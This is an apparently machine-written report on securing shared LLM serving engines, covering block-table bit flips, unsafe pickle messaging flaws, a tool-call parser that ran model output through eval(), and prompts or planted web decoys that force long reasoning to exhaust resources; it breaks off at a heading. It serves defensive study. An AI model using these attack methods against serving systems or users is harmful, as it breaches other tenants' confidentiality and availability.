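# Reliable LLM Serving under Software and Hardware Attacks

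## How a shared LLM server works and who can attack it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. To write an answer, the model normally runs once for every token, and each run uses billions of stored numbers called weights. This computation requires accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which few customers own. Users therefore rarely run these models themselves (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, *From Models to Services*, 2026). Instead, a provider hosts the model, and customers reach it over the internet through an application programming interface (API).

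A serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, is the software that schedules customers' requests and runs the model on accelerators. One engine serves many tenants at once. Tenants are users or organisations that share the system but have no reason to trust one another. The engine is fairly ordinary software, with queues, lookup tables, caches and network sockets, and it can leak one tenant's prompt to another even if the model refuses every harmful request.

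### The path of one request

Suppose a user sends "The capital of France is" to a machine that runs vLLM on four GPUs. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes six processes for such a machine: an API server, an engine core and four GPU workers. The API server receives the web request, and its tokenizer turns the text into a list of integers, one per token. The API server also loads any picture or sound file sent with the request, so it decodes files from untrusted users.

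The integers then go to the engine core. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the next steps through the August 2025 code. The engine core puts the request in a waiting queue and runs a loop. On each pass, the scheduler selects which requests will advance and reserves memory for them. The GPU workers run the model and pick a new token for each request that is ready for one. The engine appends the token, turns it back into text and checks whether the model has produced its end marker or the answer has reached its length limit. If either has happened, the request is finished and the engine frees its memory.

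The generated text may then pass through an output parser. Models that use tools write their tool calls as text, and reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, so vLLM includes parsers that extract these parts. Whoever writes the prompt has considerable influence over the output, so the parser must also handle text that an attacker may have shaped. The API server then sends the result back, often token by token.

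### Prefill, decode and continuous batching

The model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud* that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode because each step has to read all the model's weights again to produce one more token.

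With a single user, most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity sits idle during decode. Batching uses this capacity. Because all requests need the same weights, the GPU can read them once and apply them to many requests. Under continuous batching, the engine revises the batch after every step, so finished requests leave immediately and new ones can join without waiting for the whole batch to finish. A very long prompt could still fill a step on its own, so engines can split it into chunks and spread its prefill over several steps.

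In vLLM, as Gordic describes it, the workers join the tokens of all requests in the batch into one long sequence. Position numbers and masks ensure that each request attends only to its own tokens. A single computation can thus include prompts from different users, and their separation depends on correct indexing.

### The KV cache and the block table

To produce a token, the model's attention layers compare the current position with all earlier ones, using two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. The engine stores these vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

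This cache is large. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023), which introduced vLLM, gives figures for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model. Each token needs 2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes, or about 800 kilobytes, so a request of 2,048 tokens takes up to 1.6 gigabytes. Memory therefore limits how many requests a GPU can batch. Earlier engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory per request, long enough for the longest possible answer, and only 20.4 to 38.2 percent of the cache memory held actual token data.

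Kwon and colleagues addressed this problem with paging, a technique borrowed from operating systems. Their engine, vLLM, divides the cache into blocks of equal size and assigns free blocks from anywhere in memory as a request grows. In their tests, vLLM served two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the same latency.

The price is an extra lookup. A request's tokens no longer lie in one place, so the engine keeps a block table, which says which physical memory block holds each part of the request's KV cache. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, write the lookup for token position p and block size B as

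block = floor(p / B), offset = p mod B

with all counts starting at zero. vLLM's default block holds 16 tokens. Position 20 therefore lies in logical block 1, because 16 goes into 20 once, at offset 4, because 4 is left over. "Logical" means that the number counts blocks within this one request. The request's row in the block table supplies the physical block. If the row reads 7, 3, then logical block 0 is in physical block 7 and logical block 1 is in physical block 3, and the GPU reads the entry at offset 4 of physical block 3.

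Another user's data may occupy physical block 2. The numbers 3 and 2 differ in a single bit, and a worker given the wrong number would read the other user's keys and values as if they belonged to the request. Attacks on block tables exploit this. Kwon and colleagues designed the workers to use the table as they receive it. At each step, the scheduler broadcasts the token numbers and block tables, and the workers read memory accordingly.

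vLLM's original design serves requests in order of arrival. When it runs out of cache blocks, it evicts the most recent arrivals and restores or recomputes their cache later. One tenant's heavy memory use can therefore delay another tenant's answer.

### Prefix caching and speculative decoding

Many requests begin with the same tokens, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. Prefix caching lets a new request reuse the KV cache that an earlier request produced for those tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each full block from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so a match covers all the text up to the end of that block. Partly filled blocks are not reused. If two prompts share their first 40 tokens and each block holds 16, the second prompt can reuse two blocks, or 32 tokens, and the engine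 computes the other eight again.

The engine also counts how many requests are using each block. When the count falls to zero, the block becomes free, but its contents stay usable until the engine needs the space, so a request can reuse blocks left by a user who has already disconnected. Reuse should not change the answer, but it makes the first token arrive sooner, and another user can measure the difference. To prevent such measurements between tenants, vLLM accepts a "cache salt", a value included in the first block's hash, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks.

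Speculative decoding speeds up decode. A fast method, often a small draft model, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Going from left to right, the engine keeps a guess if the large model assigns it at least as much probability as the draft did. Otherwise it keeps the guess with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft's. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement token and discards the remaining guesses. With k guesses, one pass yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens. This rule gives the same distribution of answers as the large model alone, though rounding errors and changes in batch size can still alter individual outputs, according to vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*. Predictable text comes out in longer bursts than surprising text, so the timing of a reply depends slightly on its content.

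### Why sharing makes serving cheap and exposed

Nearly all of these techniques exist to spread the cost of the hardware over many users. Batching lets requests share each read of the model's weights, paging lets them share memory, and prefix caching lets them reuse finished work. Zhou and colleagues note that the same optimisations create interference between tenants. A long request can slow others in its batch, and a cache hit can reveal what another user has typed.

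Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Gu and others, who tested 17 commercial API providers in the second half of 2024. They detected prompt caching at eight, and seven of those shared the cache across users. Providers may have changed their settings in the two years since, but sharing a cache between strangers was a normal commercial choice at the time.

A customer can pay to avoid sharing a server. The model provider Cohere, for example, offers dedicated single-tenant infrastructure, according to its *Security Model*. This removes other customers from the engine, but it also gives up the savings from sharing. A malicious model file or a dishonest administrator would threaten a single-customer server just as much.

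### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort harm under these three headings, and each needs some adapting to a serving system.

Confidentiality means that prompts, answers, cached keys and values, and private model weights reach only the people entitled to them. Even a partial leak breaches confidentiality, such as when an attacker learns only that another tenant's prompt begins with a certain sentence.

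Integrity means that each user receives what the promised model would compute from that user's own input, and that the server runs no code beyond the computation its operator intended. Bit-for-bit equality would be too strict a test, because batching and hardware differences change results slightly. Zhou and colleagues instead ask that, for every input x,

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

where M(x) is the distribution of complete outputs from the model the customer contracted for, S(x) is the distribution the service actually delivers, D is an agreed measure of distance, and ε is the tolerance for harmless numerical differences. (They also require a correct bill.) The tolerance is unavoidable, and it is awkward for defenders, since a small enough corruption fits inside it.

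Availability means that the service answers within a useful time and at a bounded cost. A chatbot that takes ten minutes to produce its first word is effectively unavailable, even if it has not crashed.

A single event can violate more than one of these properties. If a worker reads another user's block, the answer is wrong, which violates integrity. If the other user's text appears in that answer, the event also violates confidentiality.

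### Four attackers

What an attacker can do depends mostly on the access they start with. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, sort attackers of AI systems by access, and much the same division works for a serving engine.

A remote client can only send requests and watch the replies. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) assumes a client who has no special privileges or access to source code and sends only well-formed requests, but who controls their content and timing and can cancel them midway. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) adds that such a client may open several accounts to get around per-account rate limits. What an attacker can do also depends on which parts of the server the operator has left reachable. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that the engine's API key protects only some of its web addresses. Someone who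 can reach the server directly may be able to pause it or change the model's weights without a key, so the guide recommends a proxy that forwards requests only to the intended addresses.

An attacker may be a tenant who runs their own code on the same physical machine as the engine, perhaps in a rented virtual machine. Wang and colleagues assume that the operating system and hypervisor work correctly, so this attacker cannot directly read or write the engine's memory. The attacker can still time the shared hardware, compete for it or disturb it. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows. An ordinary API customer sends text and cannot run programs on the machine. These attacks therefore matter only where a provider lets outsiders run programs on its inference machines, or where an attacker has already broken in.

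A compromised worker or operator controls part of the serving system, such as a GPU worker process or an administrator's account. With full control of the host, this attacker can read prompts directly, without a side channel. Controlling even one worker helps an attacker go further, because vLLM's traffic between machines is unprotected by default, and its security guide tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Many parties could be insiders. Cohere's list of those that should not see a customer's plaintext includes its own operators and support staff, the cloud provider, anyone with access to the host, and the deployment's orchestration software. The main defence against this attacker is trusted execution environments, processor features that isolate code and data even from the machine's operator.

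Banerjee and colleagues mention that an attacker with physical access to the machine could use debug ports, memory dumps or cold-boot attacks, which recover data from memory chips shortly after a power cut. The attacker could also cause faults, but Wang and colleagues note that this is demanding because electromagnetic pulses require closeness to the chip and a laser typically requires opening its package. Few people can get that close to the hardware in a guarded data centre, but a customer who has the model on a device in their own building already has physical access.

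Attackers can also move from one position to another. A remote client who exploits a bug to run code on a worker gains the same position as a compromised worker. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a longer attack, in which a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated memory accesses, and these flip bits in the model's weights.

### Attacks and random faults

Hardware faults can occur without an attacker. Noor and colleagues describe silent data corruption, in which a wrong value is used without any error being reported, as unavoidable in large accelerator clusters. Existing reliability measures may not be enough against attacks, because an attacker chooses where and when to cause a fault and can try again.

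An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can target the block table, which a random flip would rarely hit. Wang and colleagues point out that trained networks tolerate many random changes to their weights, whereas a change to one block-table entry redirects a read to a different memory location. Figures from Kwon and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how rarely a random flip would hit the table. Their 13-billion-parameter model has 26 gigabytes of weights and 12 gigabytes of cache, which holds about 15,700 tokens. At 16 tokens per block and four bytes per entry, the entries for a full cache take up about 4 kilobytes. A random bit flip in all this memory would hit one of them about once in ten million times.

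Timing matters because most of the engine's state is short-lived. A corrupted cache entry does harm only while a request is using it, but an attacker can time requests so that the corruption and the use coincide. Timing can also trigger software bugs. A crash that requires two particular requests and a badly timed cancellation might happen once a year by accident, but many times an hour once someone knows how to cause it.

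The usual remedies for random faults are less effective against an attacker, who can cause the same fault repeatedly. Rerunning a failed request works well after a random fault because the fault is unlikely to recur, but an attacker can trigger it again. A second server protects against chance failures in the first, but if both run the same software, the same malicious request can make both fail. Error rates from normal operation are therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack.

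Rowhammer gives the attacker limited control, because it can flip only the weak bits in a particular memory chip. Once a busy server has used and reused all its blocks, Wang and colleagues' method can also no longer predict exactly which block holds a chosen victim's data, so the attacker has to guess and may affect the wrong person's request or achieve nothing.

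## Running an attacker's code on the server

An attacker who can run code inside the serving engine can reach whatever the engine's process can reach, which usually includes prompts, answers, model weights and credentials for other systems. Security engineers call this remote code execution when the attacker runs the code over a network. In LLM serving, many of the known cases come from the same shortcut in how an engine's processes format the data they send each other.

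### Why reading a pickle can run code

A program keeps its data in memory as objects that point to one another, but a network connection carries only a sequence of bytes. Serialisation turns the objects into bytes, and deserialisation rebuilds them at the other end. JSON, a common text format, can describe only simple values such as numbers, strings and lists. A malicious JSON message may contain wrong values, but it has no way to call a function.

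Python's pickle format can store almost any Python object, including objects that need special steps to rebuild. To allow this, a pickle consists of instructions that the program loading it carries out in order. Some of them look up a function by name and call it with arguments taken from the pickle. Normally that function creates an object of the right class, but a malicious sender can name a function that starts another program, and the loading program will call it. No patch to Python will remove this danger, because calling functions named in the pickle is part of how the format works.

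Because the call happens during reading, a check on the finished object comes too late. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850* describes this mistake in LMDeploy, an open-source serving engine, which unpickled each incoming message and only then checked whether it was the expected kind. (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.)

Pickle is safe when every sender can be trusted, as an engine's own processes normally can. It becomes risky when an operator spreads those processes over several machines, because their messages then cross a network that other people may be able to reach.

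### ShadowMQ

In 2024 researchers at the security company Oligo found a vulnerability in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between processes, and used a convenience function that unpickled every message. Unpickling can execute code contained in a message, and the network socket required no password, so anyone who could connect to it could run code on the server. Meta fixed the vulnerability by replacing pickle with JSON.

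Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, reports the same combination in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied files from one project to another, in places line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects.

Oligo recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max, so the flaw was exploitable in at least these two. Its evidence on how many inference servers were exposed is weaker. The researchers searched the public internet for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens and found thousands of sockets, but much software unrelated to LLMs also uses ZeroMQ. Oligo reports that some clearly belonged to production inference servers but doesn't give a number.

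The conditions an attacker needed also varied. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the vLLM flaw affected only multi-machine deployments that still used the old V0 engine. In those deployments, the secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker would have to take over the primary machine or impersonate it on the network. Modular's engine was vulnerable only with an experimental cache option switched on, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*.

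The projects responded differently. Modular moved to MessagePack, a compact binary alternative to JSON. NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from someone who knows a secret key. Oligo lists vLLM as fixed because the newer V1 engine had become the default, but vLLM's maintainers said they had decided not to fix the older V0 engine because the change would have been invasive. They told users to keep the machines on a secure network. When Oligo published, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang had only incomplete fixes.

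The same mistake kept appearing after it was publicized. In February 2026 it turned up in the engine LightLLM, this time over WebSockets, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). Orca Security found two more unauthenticated pickle sockets in SGLang. Both listened on every network interface by default and had no fix when Orca published. Another followed in July, in SGLang's expert-parallel backup feature, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes an exposed scheduler socket in KTransformers versions up to 0.5.3, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes one in versions up to 0.6.3.

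Copying doesn't explain all of these flaws. Several are in features that split serving across machines, for example by running prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another. Each such feature needs a new channel for messages, and pickle is the quickest way for a Python developer to build one.

### LMCache in October 2026

LMCache is add-on software that keeps KV caches outside the engine so that several workers can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that workers reach over a ZeroMQ socket. The security company JFrog disclosed on 7 October 2026 that this socket had no authentication and that the server unpickled one type of message. An attacker could therefore run code on the server by sending a single message. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the unpickling happened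 while the server was reading the message's arguments, before it checked the message's type.

The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, entered with version 0.3.9 in October 2025, a month before the ShadowMQ report, and stayed for a year.

JFrog scored the LMCache flaw 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. That score assumes a server that other machines can reach. By default, LMCache listens only on localhost, so it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, and an attacker would already need to be running code there. But the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster, made the server listen on every network interface, which allowed other machines to connect. The official container images also ran it as root, the account with full privileges.

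CVSS scores depend heavily on such assumptions. For Meta's original flaw, The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores, 6.3 and 9.3.

No fixed release was available for nine days. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as the fix. This version replaces pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted types, binds the example deployments to localhost, and runs the containers without root.

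### A memory error in llama.cpp

CVE-2026-137567 is a flaw in llama.cpp that a safer message format would not have prevented. The engine is written in C and C++ and is popular with people who run models on their own computers. Its optional RPC server lets one machine use another's memory and processor, so several machines can share the work of running one model. The client creates tensors (arrays of numbers) in the server's memory and has the server copy data between them.

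Before each copy, the server should check that the destination lies inside the memory set aside for it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the server skipped this check if the destination tensor had zero elements. The copied data could then land in memory that the client should not be able to access. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the server also gives clients the addresses of its buffers during normal operation, so an attacker can choose where to write the data.

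A pickle lets an attacker call a function, which works the same way every time. A stray write only changes some bytes, so the attacker has to find bytes that later control what the program does, and many attempts will probably crash it first. But an individual memory error is easier to fix, because the developer can add the missing check without changing the message format.

Finding all the vulnerable places in the code is difficult. Faisal reports that this was the third critical flaw in the RPC component in about five weeks. Another flaw in the component, published in August, remained after an earlier repair that rejected only one kind of bad input. The report of that flaw was closed automatically for inactivity, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026).

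An attacker can use the November flaw only by connecting to the RPC server, which has no built-in authentication. Someone who runs llama.cpp on a single machine and never starts that server isn't affected. The project's documentation had already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network. The developers released the fix, build b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before the disclosure.

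### Malicious model files

An attacker who can't connect to the server may still be able to run code on it through a malicious model file. PyTorch's traditional format for model weights uses pickle, which can execute code when the server loads the file. The attacker needs either an operator who downloads the file or write access to a location the server loads models from.

ZenML, a tool for managing machine-learning pipelines, had a flaw of the second kind. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68772* (2026), an attacker with write access to a shared store could replace a saved object with a malicious pickle, whose code would run for whichever user or pipeline next loaded it. A third SGLang flaw that Orca Security reported also works through a file, which a user has to load with a script for replaying recorded requests. Orca scored it 7.8, compared with 9.8 for the two network flaws, because the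 attack depends on a user loading the file.

The safetensors format avoids the problem for weights by storing plain numbers and a description of their layout. But some models also come with their own Python code, and a safe weight format does not protect the server from that code.

### Gateways

Many companies put a gateway, such as the widely used open-source LiteLLM, in front of their models. Applications send every request to the gateway, which forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic or the company's own engine. The gateway is an attractive target because applications have to be able to reach it and it needs the keys for all these services.

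The LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42271 was in a feature that let users test a tool server before saving its settings. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some tool servers are programs that run on the gateway's own machine, so their settings included the command for starting them. LiteLLM ran whatever command it received. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271*, anyone with a valid gateway key could run a command this way, because LiteLLM didn't check the user's role. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw.

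An attacker therefore needed network access to the gateway and a key with the lowest privileges. In some configurations, the attacker did not need a key at all. Microsoft (2026) describes how attackers could combine the flaw with CVE-2026-48710, a bug in the web library Starlette that weakened the login check.

### Parsers that run the model's output

The vLLM flaw CVE-2025-9141 is the only engine flaw in this section that an ordinary customer could have triggered with a prompt. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, converts the text of each tool call's arguments into Python values. If the parser didn't recognise an argument's type, it passed the text to Python's eval() function, which runs text as code.

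CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw* lists three conditions: the operator must have enabled tool calling, the operator must have chosen this parser, and the argument's type must be undefined or unrecognised. Customers normally send their tool definitions with the request, so an attacker could probably arrange the last condition themselves. The attacker would then have to get the model to use code of their choice as the argument, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) describes. This is not very difficult with models trained to follow instructions.

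The flaw had a severity score of 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that it was not rated critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That rating makes sense for a company's internal server, but less sense for a public API that gives credentials to anyone who signs up. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.0, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

### What attackers have exploited

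The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers have used in practice. In 2026, CISA added flaws in several pieces of AI infrastructure, with gateways prominent among them.

The first LiteLLM entry is CVE-2026-42208, a database flaw in the code that checks customers' keys. CISA added it on 8 May with a three-day deadline, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attacks had begun in late April, days after the flaw became public. CISA added the command flaw CVE-2026-42271 on 8 June (GCVE, 2026). *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, Starlette and the workflow tool Kestra on 2 September. By 10 November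 the catalogue also included GPUStack, software for managing GPU clusters, according to *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (Jack, 2026).

There is much less evidence that attackers have exploited the engines themselves. Faisal found that the llama.cpp flaw was not in the catalogue on 27 November. HOL's *vLLM has remote code execution vulnerability in the tool call parser* (2025) reports that the sources it tracks had not marked the parser flaw as exploited when HOL checked them in October 2026. Oligo's evidence for ShadowMQ consists of its own demonstrations and its scan.

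This may mean only that worker sockets usually sit behind a firewall and gateways often don't. But attacks on gateways are also easier to notice, so the absence of worker sockets from the catalogue is weak evidence that they are safe. The security company Wiz runs honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do to them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* mostly names gateways, agent frameworks and databases, and nobody is likely to build a decoy out of a large GPU cluster. An attack on a worker socket would often be a later step in an intrusion, inside a network where few people are watching. JFrog's LMCache advisory included no way for operators to tell whether someone had already attacked their server.

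CISA's catalogue lists the LiteLLM command flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown", but Wiz reports that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to the flaw. *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (Torres, 2026) lists three more LiteLLM flaws that the company VulnCheck counts as exploited and CISA does not.

Microsoft investigated one LiteLLM intrusion in detail. It judged that the attackers had probably entered through the exposed gateway, which was consistent with the combined use of the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. They first collected keys and passwords from the gateway's environment variables, the settings that a process receives when it starts. They then installed a disguised program, removed rival cryptocurrency miners and prepared the machine to run their own. They used the stolen database password to copy the gateway's stored model settings and customer keys. Finally, they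 added their own login key so that they could return. The attack required no knowledge of neural networks, although the attackers knew where LiteLLM stores keys and passwords.

### How well the defences work

Replacing pickle with a format that carries only data is the strongest remedy for the ShadowMQ flaws, because it works no matter who connects. The change takes some work, and old and new versions of a program may no longer be able to exchange messages. It does not fix a missing bounds check or a gateway that runs commands by design.

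NVIDIA's remedy is HMAC, which attaches to each message a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and can reject a mismatch before unpickling the message. This stops attackers without the key, but not a compromised worker that holds it. Anyone who taps the network can still read the messages, so confidentiality also requires encryption. Part of vLLM's unprotected traffic between machines runs over PyTorch Distributed, which omits authorisation for speed, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere, according to vLLM's security guide.

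Security then depends entirely on the private network, which has failed in some unexpected ways. vLLM let operators specify a private address for one of its PyTorch services. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch listened on every network interface regardless and its developers considered this intentional, so vLLM had to add a workaround. In the LMDeploy case, an attacker could use an unauthenticated web request to make the engine connect to an address the attacker chose, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*. Blocking incoming connections to the message socket would not have helped. With GPUStack, a proxy on the same machine gave any visitor administrator rights, although putting a proxy in front of the server is standard advice. A private network is still worth having, but operators need to test from outside what it blocks and restrict outgoing connections too.

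Least privilege means giving each process only the access it needs, which limits the damage after a break-in. It has to work without human help, because attackers are fast. Sharma and Sedai (2026), in *Breached in 86 seconds*, reconstructed an incident in which credentials for a second identity had left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package landed in an inference container. Microsoft recommends separate keys with spending limits for each team, narrow database permissions and a managed store for secrets in place of environment variables. A managed store doesn't fully protect a key, because the gateway has to hold the key in memory to use it, and Wiz saw attackers read LiteLLM's master key from there. A spending limit still works after a key is stolen. Least privilege on a GPU worker can protect the rest of the company, but it can't protect the weights and prompts, because the worker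 needs access to them.

Parsers are good candidates for a sandbox, a restricted environment for code that handles untrusted input. A tool-call parser takes in text and returns a few values, so it needs no network, credentials or GPU access. An attacker who exploited the vLLM flaw inside such a sandbox would have gained very little. Sandboxes have flaws too, so it is better to remove eval() from the parser first. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* reports that the security company Zenity recorded attacks on another LiteLLM flaw, including attempts to escape a sandbox.

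Patching closes known holes, and speed matters. Zenity recorded hundreds of attempts on that LiteLLM flaw the day the patch came out. Wiz warns that attackers read the fixes in open-source code and start work before the flaw has a CVE number. But installing every update at once is also risky. In October 2026 someone poisoned version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, and servers that installed it lost their cloud, AI and login credentials, according to Alum (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*. Alum advised going back to version 1.106.2 and replacing the keys.

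## Requests that crash or slow a shared engine

An attacker who can't run code on a server may still be able to stop it from serving other tenants, often by sending only requests that the engine accepts as valid. These requests can crash a worker, use up the machine's memory, or occupy the scheduler or GPU for so long that other tenants get no answer.

### From a rejected guess to a dead worker

CVE-2026-54234 is a flaw in vLLM's speculative decoding. When the large model rejects a draft model's guess, the engine draws a replacement token. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* (2026) traces one such replacement in a test with a small Qwen3 model.

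The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, numbered from 0 to 151,935. The test ran several overlapping requests that used ordinary features, such as structured output, which forces answers into a set format, and cancelled some midway. During the test, the engine drew token 151,936, one past the end of the vocabulary. The next step converted this invalid number to -1. vLLM also writes -1 as harmless padding in unused positions, but this position held the request's actual next token. The engine then copied the -1 into the draft model's input.

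A model first looks up each input token in its embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. No row is numbered -1. Soon after the lookup, usually during the attention computation, an assertion failed on the GPU (an assertion is a check that stops a program when something supposedly impossible has happened). The worker crashed, and every tenant's requests failed. New requests also failed until someone restarted the worker, and the attacker could then send the same sequence again.

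Filtering the requests would not have prevented the crash, because each one was valid and the bad number arose inside the engine. The attack required an engine that used speculative decoding. The report demonstrates the crash through vLLM's gRPC interface, an alternative to its usual web API, so an operator who exposed only the web API may have been safe.

The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and version 0.24.0 fixed it. The first affected version is less certain, since OSV lists versions from 0.17.1 while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026) lists every version before the fix. The original report was based on tests of 0.17.1 alone. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* also lists three commercial products that use vLLM as affected. Operators who could not update could presumably have turned off speculative decoding, though this would have slowed answers for everyone.

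### Small files that fill the memory

A compressed image can take up far more space in memory than on disk. nchika (2026), in *Decompression Bomb*, a technical note written by an LLM, measured a 10.3-kilobyte file containing an image of 16,383 by 16,383 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, that image needs about 805 megabytes once decoded. To guard against such files, Pillow, the Python library that vLLM uses to open images, warns when an image exceeds a set number of pixels and refuses it above twice that number. By default, Pillow refuses images above about 179 million pixels, so it would reject this one, which has 268 million.

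The setting applies to the whole process, and any code in the process can change it. vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models that accept images, changed it when it started (Ferris, 2026, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*). Clients could then bring down the service without logging in, by sending images that exhausted the machine's main memory. This flaw, CVE-2026-116177, also scored 7.5 and affected versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x. It presumably threatened only servers that loaded the Nemotron-VL code.

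The flaw became public in October 2026, but many operators had probably installed the fix by then, because it came with version 0.25.0 and a vulnerability record from August already mentions version 0.26.0. For those who hadn't updated, Ferris recommends putting a login in front of the server and restricting who may send images, though a login doesn't stop a malicious customer.

Several other vLLM flaws show how limits can fail. vLLM capped videos at 32 frames by default, but a second way of submitting video skipped the check, according to Intruder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) describes how the engine read a whole audio upload into memory before comparing its size with the 25-megabyte limit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) reports the same mistake in the code that turns token numbers back into text. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) describes a request that could carry an unlimited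 list of prompts. Each prompt took its own place in the engine, but a limit on the number of requests would have counted the whole list as one.

These mistakes also occur outside vLLM. In November, OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy* (2026) described a flaw in LMDeploy's proxy that let attackers exhaust memory without logging in.

### Prompts that produce very long answers

A prompt that delays a model's end marker makes the provider do more work. *Chatter Attack* (2026) traces these attacks to the "sponge examples" of Shumailov and others (2021), which were designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Later methods, such as Engorgio, search for prompts that make the end marker less likely at every step. These prompts tend to be gibberish, and *ReasoningBomb* (2026) points out that a filter for improbable text catches them easily.

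Reasoning models make the attacker's job easier because they already write long chains of thought. They may do so even for a sum like 2 + 3 (*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Inducing Overthink* (2026), Wang, Cao and colleagues altered the logic of problems to make models reason for longer. Across four reasoning models, this made outputs up to 26.1 times longer on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

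ReasoningBomb uses short prompts that read naturally, so a gibberish filter doesn't catch them. They produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). The survey also covers OverThink, which hides decoy problems in public web pages. An application that retrieves such a page does extra reasoning on the decoy but still gives a suitable answer, so its user may notice only the delay. The overhead reached 46 times with general-purpose decoys and 7.8 times with decoys tailored to the page. The attacker doesn't need an account, and the application's owner pays for the tokens.

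All these figures describe only the manipulated request itself. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* found that other tenants are mostly unaffected. Its experiment ran vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Even when 50 to 75 percent of the requests came from a strong long-output attack, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token, and later tokens took about 7 percent longer each. The effect is small because, with continuous batching, a long request occupies one place in the batch while short requests keep entering and leaving through the others.

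### Filling the cache

That protection depends on free memory, which the same paper's Fill and Squeeze attack uses up. The attacker first sends requests that produce long answers until the KV cache is nearly full. Suppose 100 cache blocks are free, the first request in the queue needs 120, and the one behind it needs 10. A scheduler that serves strictly in order of arrival admits neither. The requests behind the first one have to wait until it is admitted, although most of them would fit.

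In the second stage, the attacker adds small requests that push the engine just past its cache limit. The engine then has to evict a running request and restore it later, often by recomputing its cache. With standard attention, the computation this takes grows roughly with the square of the request's length, so a few extra tokens from the attacker can force the engine to repeat a lot of work. The delays between tokens in the attacker's own requests grow as the cache fills, so the attacker can use them to judge when to send the small requests.

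On test hardware running the vLLM engine, the attack made the wait for a first token 75 to 742 times as long as under normal traffic. It cost 30 to 40 percent less than earlier attacks. A large provider spreads traffic over many machines, so an attacker would need more requests and could not easily choose which machine to fill.

### GRIEF

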